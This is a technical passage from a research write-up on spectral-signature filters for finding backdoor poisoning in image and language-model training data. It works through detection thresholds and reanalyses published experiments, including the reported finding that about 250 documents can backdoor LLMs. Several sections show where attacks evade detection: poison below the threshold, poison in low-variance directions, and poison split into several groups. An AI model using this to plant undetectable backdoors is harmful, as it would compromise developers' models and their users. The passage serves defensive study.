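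The fitted cut-off differs most from the common rule when the spike is weak. At ℓ = 1.05, hardly any points score high enough to be more likely poisoned than clean. If deleting a clean point is as bad as keeping a poisoned one, the fitted cut-off would delete about three points, which would show the defender that the filter cannot clean this class. The common rule would delete 300 points, 260 of them clean, without revealing this.

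Each step can fail, and the first becomes unreliable near the threshold. At ℓ = 1.2 the top eigenvalue is 4.03 and the noise interval ends at 4.00, so a 1% error in λ can hide the spike. At ℓ = 1.5 the spike remains visible after a 1% error, which is roughly what to expect from 4,000 points, but the estimate of ε would be 6.2% or 3.7% instead of 5%. The cut-off is less sensitive, changing from 2.53 to 2.43 or 2.67, because it depends on ε mainly through a logarithm.

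With 4,000 points, the skewness has a standard error of about 0.04. At ℓ = 1.5, an error of this size shifts the estimate of ε by about half a percentage point. At ℓ = 1.05, the skewness is only 0.043, and changing it by one standard error in either direction gives estimates from 1.6% to 40%. A small cluster of unusual clean images could also distort the estimate, just as it could lead to the wrong choice of sign.

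A more serious problem is that the formula always returns a value of ε between 0 and one half, even for a clean class. If a clean class varies strongly along one natural direction and that variation is symmetric, the skewness is near zero and the formula reports that half the class is poisoned. The fourth moment provides a check. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian, for which it is zero. For two groups it should equal

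α⁴(1 − 6ε(1−ε))/(ε(1−ε)).

At α² = 1/3, this excess kurtosis is 1.67 for 5% poison and −0.22 for two equal groups. The standard error with 4,000 points is about 0.08, so a Gaussian direction of natural variation, whose excess kurtosis is near zero, would fit neither value. Passing the check would not prove that the smaller group is poison, since a class of clean images can also consist of two groups.

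### Filters that stop when the top eigenvalue looks normal

Another way to decide how many points to delete, taken from robust statistics, is to remove some points with high scores, recompute the covariance and repeat until the top eigenvalue is no larger than clean data would produce. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains this method for estimating the mean of contaminated data. Outliers can move the mean far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ₊, then whatever outliers remain, the error of the sample mean is of order √(ελ₊), plus a term that depends on the clean data.

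For a backdoor, however, the remaining outliers matter. In the example with p = n and 5% poison at the BBP threshold, the top eigenvalue looks normal from the start, so the filter would stop without deleting anything. The poison shifts the mean by only 0.23, while the random error of a mean of 4,000 points in 4,000 dimensions has length about 1. The estimate of the mean is nearly as good as without poison, but all 200 poisoned points are still in the training set.

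The spike can also fall below the threshold partway through filtering. At a distance of 6.49, where the full spike strength is 2, this happens once the poisoned fraction drops to about 2.4%. A filter that works in small steps could stop there and leave around 95 poisoned points, whereas a single pass with a budget of 1.5 leaves four. The estimate of 95 ignores how the data's shape changes as the filter removes extreme points. Hayase and colleagues found that with 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, a backdoor succeeded on 63% of triggered test images, so leaving around 95 could be dangerous.

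The stopping value must also suit high-dimensional data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) analyses a filter that looks for a distance beyond which the data contain more points than the clean distribution's tails allow, and deletes the points beyond it. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the filter stops when the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε·log(1/ε). At ε = 5%, ε·log(1/ε) is 0.15. With p = n, sampling noise alone raises the top eigenvalue by 3. The theory avoids this problem by requiring at least about p/ε² points, which is 1.6 million for 4,000 features even without the constants and logarithms. So this stopping rule also uses ε, and it applies to data sets much larger than a single class of images.

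Constants from worst-case proofs cause the opposite problem. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) uses a filter that stops as soon as the top eigenvalue is less than 18 times an upper bound on the clean data's top eigenvalue. With p = n the clean value is 4, so the filter would stop at any eigenvalue below 72. In the two-group model with 5% poison, it would delete nothing unless the means were more than 38 standard deviations apart. An adaptive version tries successive powers of two as the bound, so the bound need not be known in advance, but the factor of 18 remains. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that a naive implementation of their filter often removed no outliers in realistic settings, so they tuned its thresholds empirically.

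These filters limit how many clean points they delete. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) describes a common version that draws a cut-off uniformly between zero and the highest score, τ_max, and deletes every point above it. A point with score τ is deleted with probability τ/τ_max, so the expected numbers of clean and poisoned points deleted are proportional to the total scores of the two groups. If the poisoned points account for more than half of the combined total, the filter removes more poisoned than clean points on average. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) uses the same condition for a filter that deletes points one by one at random, and shows that, with high probability, clean deletions exceed poisoned ones by at most a small margin. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) similarly proves that,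 in covariance estimation, each round either ends with an accurate estimate or removes more poisoned than clean points on average.

In the two-group model, this condition has a simple form. With squared scores, the poisoned points' share of the total is

(1−ε)α² + ε(1−α²),

which exceeds one half exactly when the label overlap α² does. With p = n, this means ℓ > 2, or a top eigenvalue above 4.5. Between 4 and 4.5 the poison is detectable, but a random cut-off would remove more clean than poisoned points on average. At ℓ = 2, half of the expected deletions are poisoned. Deleting the highest 1.5εn scores gives a precision of 65% at the same spike strength, but only if the defender knows ε.

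A defender who does not know ε needs to know the normal eigenvalue instead, and no general formula gives it for trained networks. Tran and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the centred representations for two classes before and after poisoning. For a given number of points, the square of this value is proportional to the top eigenvalue. The singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats. The square of the clean value was 38% larger for birds than for cats, even though both classes came from the same data set. A limit based on the clean value for birds would have flagged both poisoned classes, but it would also have allowed the squared value for cats to rise by 38% before the filter deleted any points.

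## What filters have removed from real training sets

In published experiments on trained networks, the spectral filter has removed anywhere from none to all of the poison. Few of the experiments measure the overlap or the standardised gap, but several report how many poisoned images remained after filtering, so recall can be calculated.

### The first counts, from 2018

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a common type of image classifier. For each attack, they marked 250 or 500 images from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, gave them the label of a target class, and added them to that class's 5,000 clean images. After filtering, they counted the remaining poisoned images, retrained the network and tested it on 1,000 marked test images.

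The filter left the most poisoned images behind in one attack on the bird class, where 57 of 250 survived. When the attack used 500, only 7 survived. The paper reports only these counts, and the percentages here are calculated from them. Recall was 77% (193/250) in the first case and 98.6% (493/500) in the second. If the filter followed the common rule and deleted 375 and 750 images from the class, precision was 51% and 66%.

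Many other attacks left nothing. The next table adds up the paper's full results, including those for VGG, an older type of image network.

| Network and poison per attack | Attacks | Attacks with no survivors | Most survivors | Recall over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 250 images | 18 | 9 | 57 | 97.4% |
| Residual network, 500 images | 18 | 11 | 7 | 99.8% |
| VGG, 500 images | 18 | 13 | 23 | 99.5% |

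With 250 images, nearly all the poisoned images that the filter missed came from attacks that the residual network had learned less well. Twelve of the 18 attacks fooled the network on at least 95% of marked test images, and the filter missed at most one poisoned image from each of these. It missed 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1 from the other six. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger. A network that relies heavily on the trigger should place the poisoned images far from the clean ones, so the distance ‖Δ‖ depends on training as well as on the attack. Extra poisoned images can then strengthen the spike both by raising ε and by making the network learn the trigger better.

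Tran and colleagues also tried a class with more natural variation. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planted marked cars in it. The filter removed every car in all eight experiments. In eight more experiments, they planted marked pets among the cars, and the filter left at most six of the pets.

In all these results, the experimenters took the representations from the second-to-last residual unit because the filter removed the most poison there on average. This choice favours the filter, and a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer this way.

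### Estimating the gap from published singular values

Tran and colleagues published singular values for the bird and cat classes, with and without poison. These values also put limits on the standardised gap d, whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

Let λ be the variance of the poisoned class along its top eigenvector v, w the average variance within the two groups along v, and g the distance between the group means along v. The total variance splits into a part within the groups and a part between them:

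λ = w + ε(1−ε)g².

Since d is g divided by √w,

d² = (λ − w)/(w·ε(1−ε)).

The paper does not give w. But if the poisoned group is no wider than the clean one along v, then w is at most c, the clean data's largest variance in any direction. The right-hand side falls as w rises, so

d² ≥ (λ − c)/(c·ε(1−ε)).

Each variance is the squared singular value divided by the number of images. This gives c = 285 and λ = 473 for the bird class, and c = 207 and λ = 645 for the cat class. The calculation assumes that one fixed network produced both sets of representations and that each attack used 500 poisoned images. The second assumption is plausible because Tran and colleagues write that 250 images were too few to install these two backdoors properly. With ε = 500/5,500, d is at least 2.8 for birds and 5.1 for cats.

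The same table shows how far the class average moved when the poison was added. This shift equals ε times the distance between the group means. It was 6.19 for birds and 7.34 for cats, so the group means are 68 and 81 apart in the network's own units. The distance g along v cannot be larger than the full distance between the means, so d is at most 7.2 for birds and 7.8 for cats.

Comparing g with the full distance also shows that the overlap, the squared cosine between v and the line joining the two sample means, is at least 0.49 for birds and 0.81 for cats.

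The other singular values suggest that the true gaps are well above their lower limits. The two largest values for clean birds are 1,194 and 1,116, and the second and third largest for poisoned birds are 1,207 and 1,130. The cats show the same pattern. The poison seems to have added one new direction and left the main directions of natural variation almost unchanged, so v must be nearly perpendicular to them. If v were exactly perpendicular to the first two, the third-largest clean variance could replace c in the formula, and the lower limits would rise to 4.3 and 6.2.

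With Gaussian scores and a budget of 1.5, a gap of 2.8 gives a recall of about 76% and a gap of 5.1 gives 99.3%. The published removal counts that seem to belong to these two attacks are 493 of 500 (98.6%) for birds and 500 of 500 for cats. A recall of 98.6% requires a gap of about 4.75, which is within the limits for birds. The Gaussian model is therefore consistent with both counts, although any recall from 76% upward would also have fit the limits for birds.

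The published values are described in the paper's text as singular values of the matrix of representations, but the caption refers to the covariance matrix. If they were already variances, the lower limits would be only 2.1 and 3.2, but the values would be inconsistent with the mean shifts. Under the same assumptions, the top variance with poison cannot exceed c + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², which would be 1,578 for birds and 1,556 for cats. The table lists 1,613 and 1,884, so the description in the text is more likely to be right.

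### The 2021 counts and the threshold

Hayase and colleagues ran the plain filter as a baseline for SPECTRE, again on CIFAR-10 with a residual network and a budget of 1.5. In their main experiments the target class was deer. Besides one-pixel triggers, they used two subtler kinds of attack:

- A label-consistent attack uses images that really belong to the target class. The attacker makes them hard to recognise, either with a small perturbation or by blending them with another image through an image generator, and adds a patch to the corners. The network then learns to rely on the patch.
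- A periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

The table shows how many poisoned images the plain filter removed. The last row is the average number that random deletion would remove.

| Attack | 500 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 125 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471 | 103 | 0 |
| Label-consistent, perturbation (ℓ2) | 500 | 250 | 1 |
| Label-consistent, perturbation (ℓ∞) | 500 | 250 | 0 |
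| Label-consistent, image generator | 500 | 47 | 28 |
| Periodic | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Random deletion | 68 | 18 | 5 |

In the first three rows, recall falls much as it would at a threshold. For the pixel trigger, it falls from 94% to 41% when the number of poisoned images is halved, and to zero when the number is halved again. For the two perturbation attacks, it falls from 100% to almost zero in a single step.

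The two-group model can reproduce these counts with a single distance for each attack. With 4,096 features, a distance of 4.75 noise standard deviations gives 103 removals out of 250. At the same distance, the model predicts 448 removals out of 500, while the filter removed 471. With 125 images, the spike strength is 0.54, well below the BBP threshold of 0.89, so the model predicts that the filter will do no better than random deletion. For the ℓ2 attack, a distance of 6.13 puts 125 images exactly at the threshold. The model predicts 242 removals out of 250 and about 5 out of 125 at that distance, while the filter removed 250 and 1.

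This agreement is only weak evidence for the model. Each fit adjusts one number to match three counts and assumes that the distance between poisoned and clean images stays the same when the attacker plants fewer images. A network that learns the trigger less well might put the poisoned images closer to the clean ones, which would lower recall even if there were no threshold.

SPECTRE removed 122 of the 125 pixel-marked images that the plain filter missed, so the poison was still separable from the clean data. The plain filter missed it because the top eigenvector pointed in the wrong direction. Sampling noise could cause this, as in the BBP transition. So could natural variation stronger than the poison, which would also explain why the plain filter sometimes removed fewer poisoned images than random deletion would.

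The other rows fit the two-group model less well. With the image generator, recall is 19% at 250 images and 22% at 125, but under the model, an attack that the filter barely detects at 250 should be undetectable at 125. The periodic attack never crosses a threshold within the tested range, although 500 images make the backdoor work 97.5% of the time.

The number of poisoned images at which the filter starts to work also varies with the classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attack with nine more pairs of classes. Across all ten pairs, the filter removed between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images, or 78% on average. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 94 for the bird and dog pair. It removed 1, 3, 10 and 15 for four other pairs and none for the remaining five.

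These results are much worse than those of 2018, when average recall was 99.8% with 500 images. Different class pairs, triggers and choices of layer may explain part of the difference. Hayase and colleagues suspect that, in some of their hardest cases, the network merges the representations of clean and poisoned images before the layer they used.

### Attacks that work below the detection threshold

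A backdoor can work with too few poisoned images for the filter to detect. In the experiments with the deer class, 125 pixel-marked images fooled the network on 63% of marked test images, and 62 fooled it on 33%. The filter removed none of the poisoned images in either case.

Filtering may even have strengthened the attack. With 125 poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after filtering and retraining. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images, but deleting about 187 clean images raises the ratio of poisoned to clean images only from 2.5% to 2.6%. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the rise.

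Theory offers a reason why learning a trigger can be easier than detecting it. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study linear classifiers trained on Gaussian data with a backdoor, in the limit where the numbers of features and points grow together. With a squared loss, the average weight that the classifier gives to the trigger has the form

Aα/(B + Cα²),

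where α is the strength of the trigger in the training data. A and C are proportional to the share of poisoned points, and B doesn't depend on it. The weight is therefore positive for every positive share, and it grows smoothly. There is no counterpart to the BBP threshold.

The classifier has an advantage over the filter because it can use labels to learn that the trigger goes with a particular label, while the filter has to detect the trigger from the variance within one class. But a positive weight on the trigger produces a working backdoor only if the trigger outweighs the real features of the image.

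The formula also shows that strengthening the training trigger helps an attacker only up to a point. For a fixed trigger at test time, the weight peaks at a finite α and then falls. Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in the attack's success rate against a residual network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, averaged over 25 runs. A stronger trigger would probably also move the poisoned points further from the clean ones, making them easier to filter.

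### How much recall is enough

A defender wants to know whether the backdoor still works after retraining. Hayase and colleagues' ten class pairs can be compared roughly because each attack started with 500 pixel-marked images.

| Class pair | Poisoned images left | Recall | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and frog | 9 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Cat and ship | 9 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Truck and deer | 29 | 94% | 0.4% |
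| Horse and aeroplane | 41 | 92% | 4.4% |
| Dog and cat | 77 | 85% | 36% |
| Bird and dog | 83 | 83% | 68% |
| Aeroplane and truck | 103 | 79% | 66% |
| Deer and car | 217 | 57% | 99% |
| Frog and bird | 238 | 52% | 98% |
| Car and horse | 305 | 39% | 93% |

Filtering with a recall of about 80% left a backdoor that worked two times out of three. The success rate rises from 4% when 41 poisoned examples survive to 68% when 83 do. In the Gaussian model, a recall of 92% in these classes requires a standardised gap of about 3.75.

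The rows come from different pairs of classes, and some pairs are easier to confuse than others. For dogs and cats, the success rate was still 7% after SPECTRE had removed 495 of the 500 poisoned images, so part of the 36% may be ordinary misclassification. Tran and colleagues measured ordinary misclassification by testing a network trained on clean data. In one attack on the cat class, the filter removed all the poison, and 8.3% of marked images still received the attacker's label, compared with 8.0% for the clean network.

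The number of poisoned images that survive filtering seems to matter more than the number the attacker planted. In the bird and dog pair, the filter left 31 of 125 poisoned images (75% recall), and the attack succeeded 2% of the time after retraining. In the truck and deer pair, it left 29 of 500 (94% recall), and the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time.

If at most m survivors are harmless and the attacker plants N images, the filter needs a recall of at least

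1 − m/N.

To leave no more than 40 poisoned examples in the training set, a filter must remove 92% of them when there are 500, 84% when there are 250 and 68% when there are 125. As the attack gets smaller, the filter's recall drops faster than this requirement. Against the pixel attack on deer, it removed 94%, 41% and 0% of the poisoned examples at those three sizes.

The value of m depends on the trigger. The 2018 bird attack succeeded 2.0% of the time with the 57 survivors, close to the 1.2% rate for a clean network. A fresh periodic attack with 31 images succeeded 32% of the time. Survivors may also be less potent than fresh poison, because the filter leaves the images with the lowest scores. In the truck and deer pair, 29 survivors gave a success rate of 0.4%, while a fresh attack with 31 images gave 7.5%. Each figure comes from a single reported run, so the difference may be partly chance.

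The amount of poison that survives filtering may also explain why recall hardly predicted the attack's success in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. In the same experiments, every undefended attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. If an attacker poisons 10% of the data and the filter removes 90% of the poison, what remains still equals 1% of the original data, so raising recall from zero to 90% might not weaken the attack at all.

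### A fixed number of poisoned documents

CIFAR-10 experiments with one class size cannot show whether harm depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. The attacker's documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

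The study covered 72 models, trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, and 0.0035% for the smallest when it was trained on the usual amount of text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. However, the language-switching attack needed more examples when many of them appeared in the same training step, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack.

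Suppose that 100 poisoned documents left after filtering are harmless, as they were when the attacker planted only 100. If the attacker plants N documents, the filter must then remove a fraction 1 − 100/N of them, whatever the size of the training set. This required recall is 60% for 250 planted documents, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. A defender who instead assumed that poison was harmless below a fixed share of the training set would tolerate more poisoned documents as the set grew, and could leave a working backdoor in a large one.

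The required recall stays the same in a larger data set, but achieving it becomes harder. When N is much smaller than n, the spike strength is about N‖Δ‖²/n and the BBP threshold is √(p/n). The critical distance therefore satisfies

‖Δ‖² = √(pn)/N.

For fixed N and p, this critical distance grows as the fourth root of n, because adding data dilutes the poison faster than it improves the covariance estimate. If clean documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, the smallest model's training set contains about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. With 250 poisoned documents and 4,096 features per document, the critical distance rises from 26 noise standard deviations for the smallest model to 56 for the largest.

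Even at a distance of 56, the poison would increase the variance along Δ by only about 0.5%. Natural differences between documents, such as topic or language, would almost certainly create larger spikes. A filter that uses one eigenvector could hardly find such a small group in a whole pretraining corpus. It would have a better chance on a small fine-tuning set, where the same number of poisoned examples would be a much larger share of the data.

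If a filter found 150 of 250 poisoned documents in a training set of this size and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would delete about 1.5 million clean documents and have a precision of about 0.01%. Yet the developer would lose only 1% of the data, which may be acceptable. For half of the deleted documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

### True-positive and false-positive rates

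The true-positive rate is the same as recall. In the 2018 and 2021 experiments, the false-positive rate follows from the number of images the filter deleted. Chan and Ong (2019) measured both rates directly for a related filter in *Poison as a Cure*.

The paper's filter computes how the network's error changes with each input pixel, then projects these gradients onto their top eigenvector to score each image. The paper again models the gradients as a mixture of two Gaussian groups, with poison shifting the mean. The filter fits two Gaussian groups to the scores and flags one of them, rather than deleting a fixed number of images. A defender could do much the same with the fitted cut-off in the two-group model.

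The table counts only images in the target class. The first five rows are calculated from published counts, assuming that the filter deleted 1.5 times the number of poisoned images.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, worst bird attack | 250 | 77% | 3.6% |
| Tran and colleagues, same attack | 500 | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| Hayase and colleagues, one pixel | 500 | 94% | 5.6% |
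| Hayase and colleagues, one pixel | 250 | 41% | 5.4% |
| Hayase and colleagues, one pixel | 125 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Chan and Ong, one pixel, nine class pairs | 500 | 84–100% | 0.1–3.2% |
| Chan and Ong, faint overlaid image, nine class pairs | 500 | 87–96% | 0.3–2.5% |

The fitted cut-off avoids the two-thirds ceiling on precision. Across Chan and Ong's 18 attacks, precision ranges from 73% to 99%. These results show that a defender can set a useful cut-off from the scores alone when the groups are well separated. They do not test how well the ordinary filter finds the right direction, because gradients may separate the groups better than representations do.

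Chan and Ong also compared their filter with activation clustering, a defence that splits a class's representations into two clusters and treats the smaller as poison. Activation clustering did well in some cases, but in one it flagged 6% of the poisoned images and 41% of the clean ones. They also compared the attack's final success rate after their filter with its rate after the ordinary spectral filter. After filtering by spectral signatures and retraining, one-pixel attacks with 10% poison succeeded 0% to 7.2% of the time, but the defender had to know the target class and the poisoned fraction.

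More recent evaluations show that the results depend heavily on the filter's settings. The 2025 study of code models tested 28 settings across nine attack scenarios. The settings differed in the number of eigenvectors (from 1 to 50), the model that produced the representations and the share of data deleted. In six of the nine scenarios, the best settings were not the usual ones, and they lowered the attack's success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. For one attack with 5% poison and a randomly varied trigger, the success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones.

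This shows what the method can achieve, but a defender should not expect the same result, because the experimenters found the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack's success, which requires the trigger. Deleting a fixed share of the data, as they did, also puts a lower limit on the false-positive rate. A filter that deletes 15% of the data and finds all the poison still removes 5.6% of the clean examples when 10% of the data is poisoned, and 14.1% when 1% is poisoned.

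Tamang's 2026 evaluation covers CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-ray images. Tamang reports the spectral score's area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a removal budget. The evaluation also includes data sets with no poison, where the true-positive rate is undefined but the false-positive rate can still be measured. On clean CIFAR-10 data, false positives appeared with only some random seeds. Tamang found no such pattern on PneumoniaMNIST and has not yet explained the difference.

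## Where the prediction breaks down

The formulas for overlap, gap and recall assume that clean data vary equally in every direction, that poisoned points scatter around one centre in the same way as clean points, that the noise has thin tails and that the sample is very large. Representations from trained networks can violate all of these assumptions. Some violations lower the filter's recall by a few percentage points, while others reduce it to zero even for poison that lies far from the clean data.

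### Clean data with strong directions of their own

Images of one class differ from each other in systematic ways, so their representations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose clean data have extra variance s along a unit vector w perpendicular to Δ, and variance 1 in all other directions. With Δ̂ for the unit vector along Δ, the covariance is

Cov(x) = I + s·wwᵀ + ℓ·Δ̂Δ̂ᵀ.

If s is larger than ℓ, the top eigenvector is w, which has no overlap with Δ. More data doesn't help, because it brings the sample eigenvector closer to w.

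*On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2014) proves that when p and n are both large, each spike above the BBP threshold has its own sample eigenvector. The usual formula gives the overlap between the spike and its eigenvector as long as the spikes differ enough in strength. Poison with ℓ below s therefore shows up in the second eigenvector, which the filter does not use. When ℓ passes s, the two eigenvectors swap order, and the top eigenvector's overlap with the poison jumps from 0 to β².

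With p = n, 5% poison and s = 3, the jump occurs at a distance of 7.95. There the overlap rises from 0 to 0.67, the standardised gap d from 0 to 6.5, and recall from 7.5%, the chance level, to almost 100%. Without the natural direction, the filter would have reached 95% recall at a distance of 6.14.

Physicists have found the same switch in other kinds of matrix. In *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, Casaburi and Vivo (2026) study noise matrices whose entries depend on the positions of random points. Whenever their model has a threshold, the overlap jumps there because the signal's eigenvalue overtakes a noise eigenvalue. In *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025) study noise from a sparse random graph. They find a range of signal strengths in which the signal has its own visible eigenvalue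 but the top eigenvector is uncorrelated with the signal. Neither model is a sample covariance matrix, so their thresholds do not apply to the filter.

If s and ℓ are nearly equal, the sample eigenvectors mix. For two equal spikes, Bloemendal and colleagues show that the top eigenvector is randomly oriented within the plane of w and Δ, so its overlap with Δ can be anywhere from 0 to β² and averages β²/2. For 4,000 points with p = n and strengths near 3, the mixing stops once s and ℓ differ by much more than about 0.01.

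Poison is hardest for a spectral filter to find in a direction where clean data vary little. If 125 poisoned points are mixed with 5,000 clean ones, and the clean variance is 1 along Δ and 20 along w, the poison has to lie more than 28 standard deviations away before Δ has the larger variance, even with unlimited data. At a distance of 20, the two groups would not overlap along Δ, but the filter would still use w. Hayase and colleagues report that the separating direction commonly has low variance in real representations. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, they could not distinguish the groups when they plotted the class along its top two eigenvectors, although a different pair of directions separated them clearly.

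When clean variance differs across many directions, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a more general formula. Let φ(z) be the average of z/(z² − t²) over the singular values t of the noise matrix, and let φ̃(z) be the same average after adding enough zeros to match the matrix's longer side. With D(z) = φ(z)φ̃(z), a signal of singular value θ produces a top singular value ρ that satisfies D(ρ) = 1/θ². The two squared overlaps are

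−2φ(ρ)/(θ²D′(ρ)) and −2φ̃(ρ)/(θ²D′(ρ)).

A defender could estimate φ from the singular values below the top one. But the theorem assumes that the signal's direction is unrelated to the directions in which the noise is strong or weak. If the poison lies in directions where the clean data vary least, the formula overestimates the overlap.

### How a filter can do worse than chance

A strong natural direction w reduces recall to chance but cannot by itself push it lower. If poisoned and clean points have the same distribution along w, a point's score on w is unrelated to whether it is poisoned, so the filter in effect deletes points at random.

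In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues with 125 poisoned images, the filter removes 187 of 5,125 images. Deleting that many at random would catch 4.6 poisoned images on average and would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. But the plain filter caught none in 17 of the 26 attacks of this size, and one to three in four others. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, even though many of the attacks resemble each other and so are not independent tests.

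The filter deletes points at the two ends of w, so it does worse than chance when a smaller share of the poisoned points than of the clean points lies there. This happens if the poisoned group is less spread out along w than the clean group and its centre lies near the middle. A tight poisoned group is plausible because w describes differences among genuine images of the target class, while poisoned images often come from another class and share a trigger that may dominate their representations.

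The filter can miss nearly all the poisoned images even when their scores are only somewhat less spread out than the clean ones. If the scores are Gaussian and the clean standard deviation is 1, deleting 187 points puts the cut-off at about 2.08. If the poisoned scores have the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.7, the filter catches 0.4 poisoned images on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it catches fewer than 0.01.

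SPECTRE handles directions in which clean data vary a lot by rescaling the data so that clean variance is about 1 in every direction. It does this with a robust covariance estimate, which limits the influence of outliers. The defence removed 131 of 250 images with a one-pixel trigger when it did not rescale, 203 when it rescaled by the ordinary sample covariance, and 249 when it used the robust estimate. The ordinary covariance does worse because it includes variance from the poisoned images.

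### Poison with its own spread

Rescaling makes the clean group round, but the poisoned group can still have a different shape. Hayase and colleagues studied a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images. After robust rescaling, the angle between the top eigenvector and the line joining the two group means was 35.7°, a squared overlap of 0.66. Deleting images by their projection on this eigenvector left 118 of the 500 poisoned images in the data.

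Sampling noise cannot explain so large an angle. SPECTRE first reduces the representations to a small number of directions, at most 100 in its published plots. With 5,500 points, γ is therefore below 0.02, and even a spike as weak as ℓ = 1 would have an overlap of 0.96, or an angle of 11°.

The misalignment comes from the spread of the poisoned group. Suppose poisoned points have extra variance τ along a unit vector u, at an angle ψ to Δ. The covariance of the whole class is

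I + ℓ·Δ̂Δ̂ᵀ + ετ·uuᵀ,

and its top eigenvector makes an angle φ with Δ, where

tan 2φ = r·sin 2ψ / (1 + r·cos 2ψ), r = τ/((1−ε)‖Δ‖²).

With ψ = 60° and r = 1.26, φ is 35.7°. At this ε, the poisoned points' standard deviation along u is slightly larger than the distance between the two means. The real group was wide along many directions, so this is only the simplest case that gives the measured angle.

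A larger data set would not reduce the angle, because the formula does not depend on the number of points. The sample eigenvector is already a good estimate of the population eigenvector, which itself points partly away from Δ. Adding more poison of the same kind would hardly reduce the angle either, since r depends on ε only through the factor 1−ε.

An overlap of 0.66 would not be very harmful if both groups had equal spread. It would multiply the gap by β = 0.81, and distant poison would still stand out. But unequal spread also means that d no longer determines recall. If poisoned scores have their centre at m and a standard deviation of q, both measured in clean standard deviations, then

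recall = Φ((m − t)/q) + Φ(−(m + t)/q).

At a cut-off of t = 2.3, increasing a group's spread from q = 1 to q = 3 lowers recall from 96% to 73% if the group is centred at 4, because many of its points then fall among the clean ones. The same increase raises recall from 10% to 47% if the group is centred at 1.

Hayase and colleagues compared the projection with scores that combine several directions. One is the squared length of the rescaled point, which counts all directions equally. Another is a quantum entropy score, which gives a direction with variance λ the weight

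exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)),

where λ₁ is the largest variance after rescaling. The constant α here is a tuning parameter, unrelated to the label overlap. At α = 0 the score is proportional to the squared length, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection on the top eigenvector. The paper uses α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

| Poisoned images | Triggers | Left by squared length | Left by entropy score | Left by projection |
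|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the attack with 500 images, the poisoned group was spread widely in many directions. A point that scored low along the top eigenvector usually stood out along others, and the squared length summed the contributions from all directions.

The 62 images varied strongly in only one direction, so adding the other directions mostly added noise. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of a clean point has a standard deviation of about 14. A shift of 5 standard deviations along one direction adds 25 to the squared length, which is only 1.8 of its standard deviations. The entropy score did at least as well as the other two scores in all three attacks, but the test was small, with one trained network per attack.

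### More than one poisoned group

If the poisoned points form several groups with different means, they split the spike strength among several directions. With m ≥ 2 groups of equal size, each at distance D from the clean mean and in directions perpendicular to each other, the largest extra variance along any single direction is εD²/m, compared with ε(1−ε)D² for one group containing the same total number of points.

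The threshold distance grows roughly as √m, where m is the number of poison groups. With p = n and 5% poison in total, it is 4.59 for one group, 6.32 for two and 7.75 for three. The threshold rises less when the groups share part of their displacement from the clean mean, and groups displaced in the same direction by the same distance behave as one.

Even above the threshold, one eigenvector cannot point toward every group. With two groups, the direction of largest variance runs from one to the other, so they lie at opposite ends of the axis, each D/√2 from the clean mean along it. A filter that uses absolute scores can catch both groups, but one that uses signed scores would miss one of them entirely, and skewness cannot be used to choose an end because the two tails are equal. In a finite sample, the eigenvector may also turn toward one group and away from the other, since the variances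 within their plane differ by only a factor of 1−ε.

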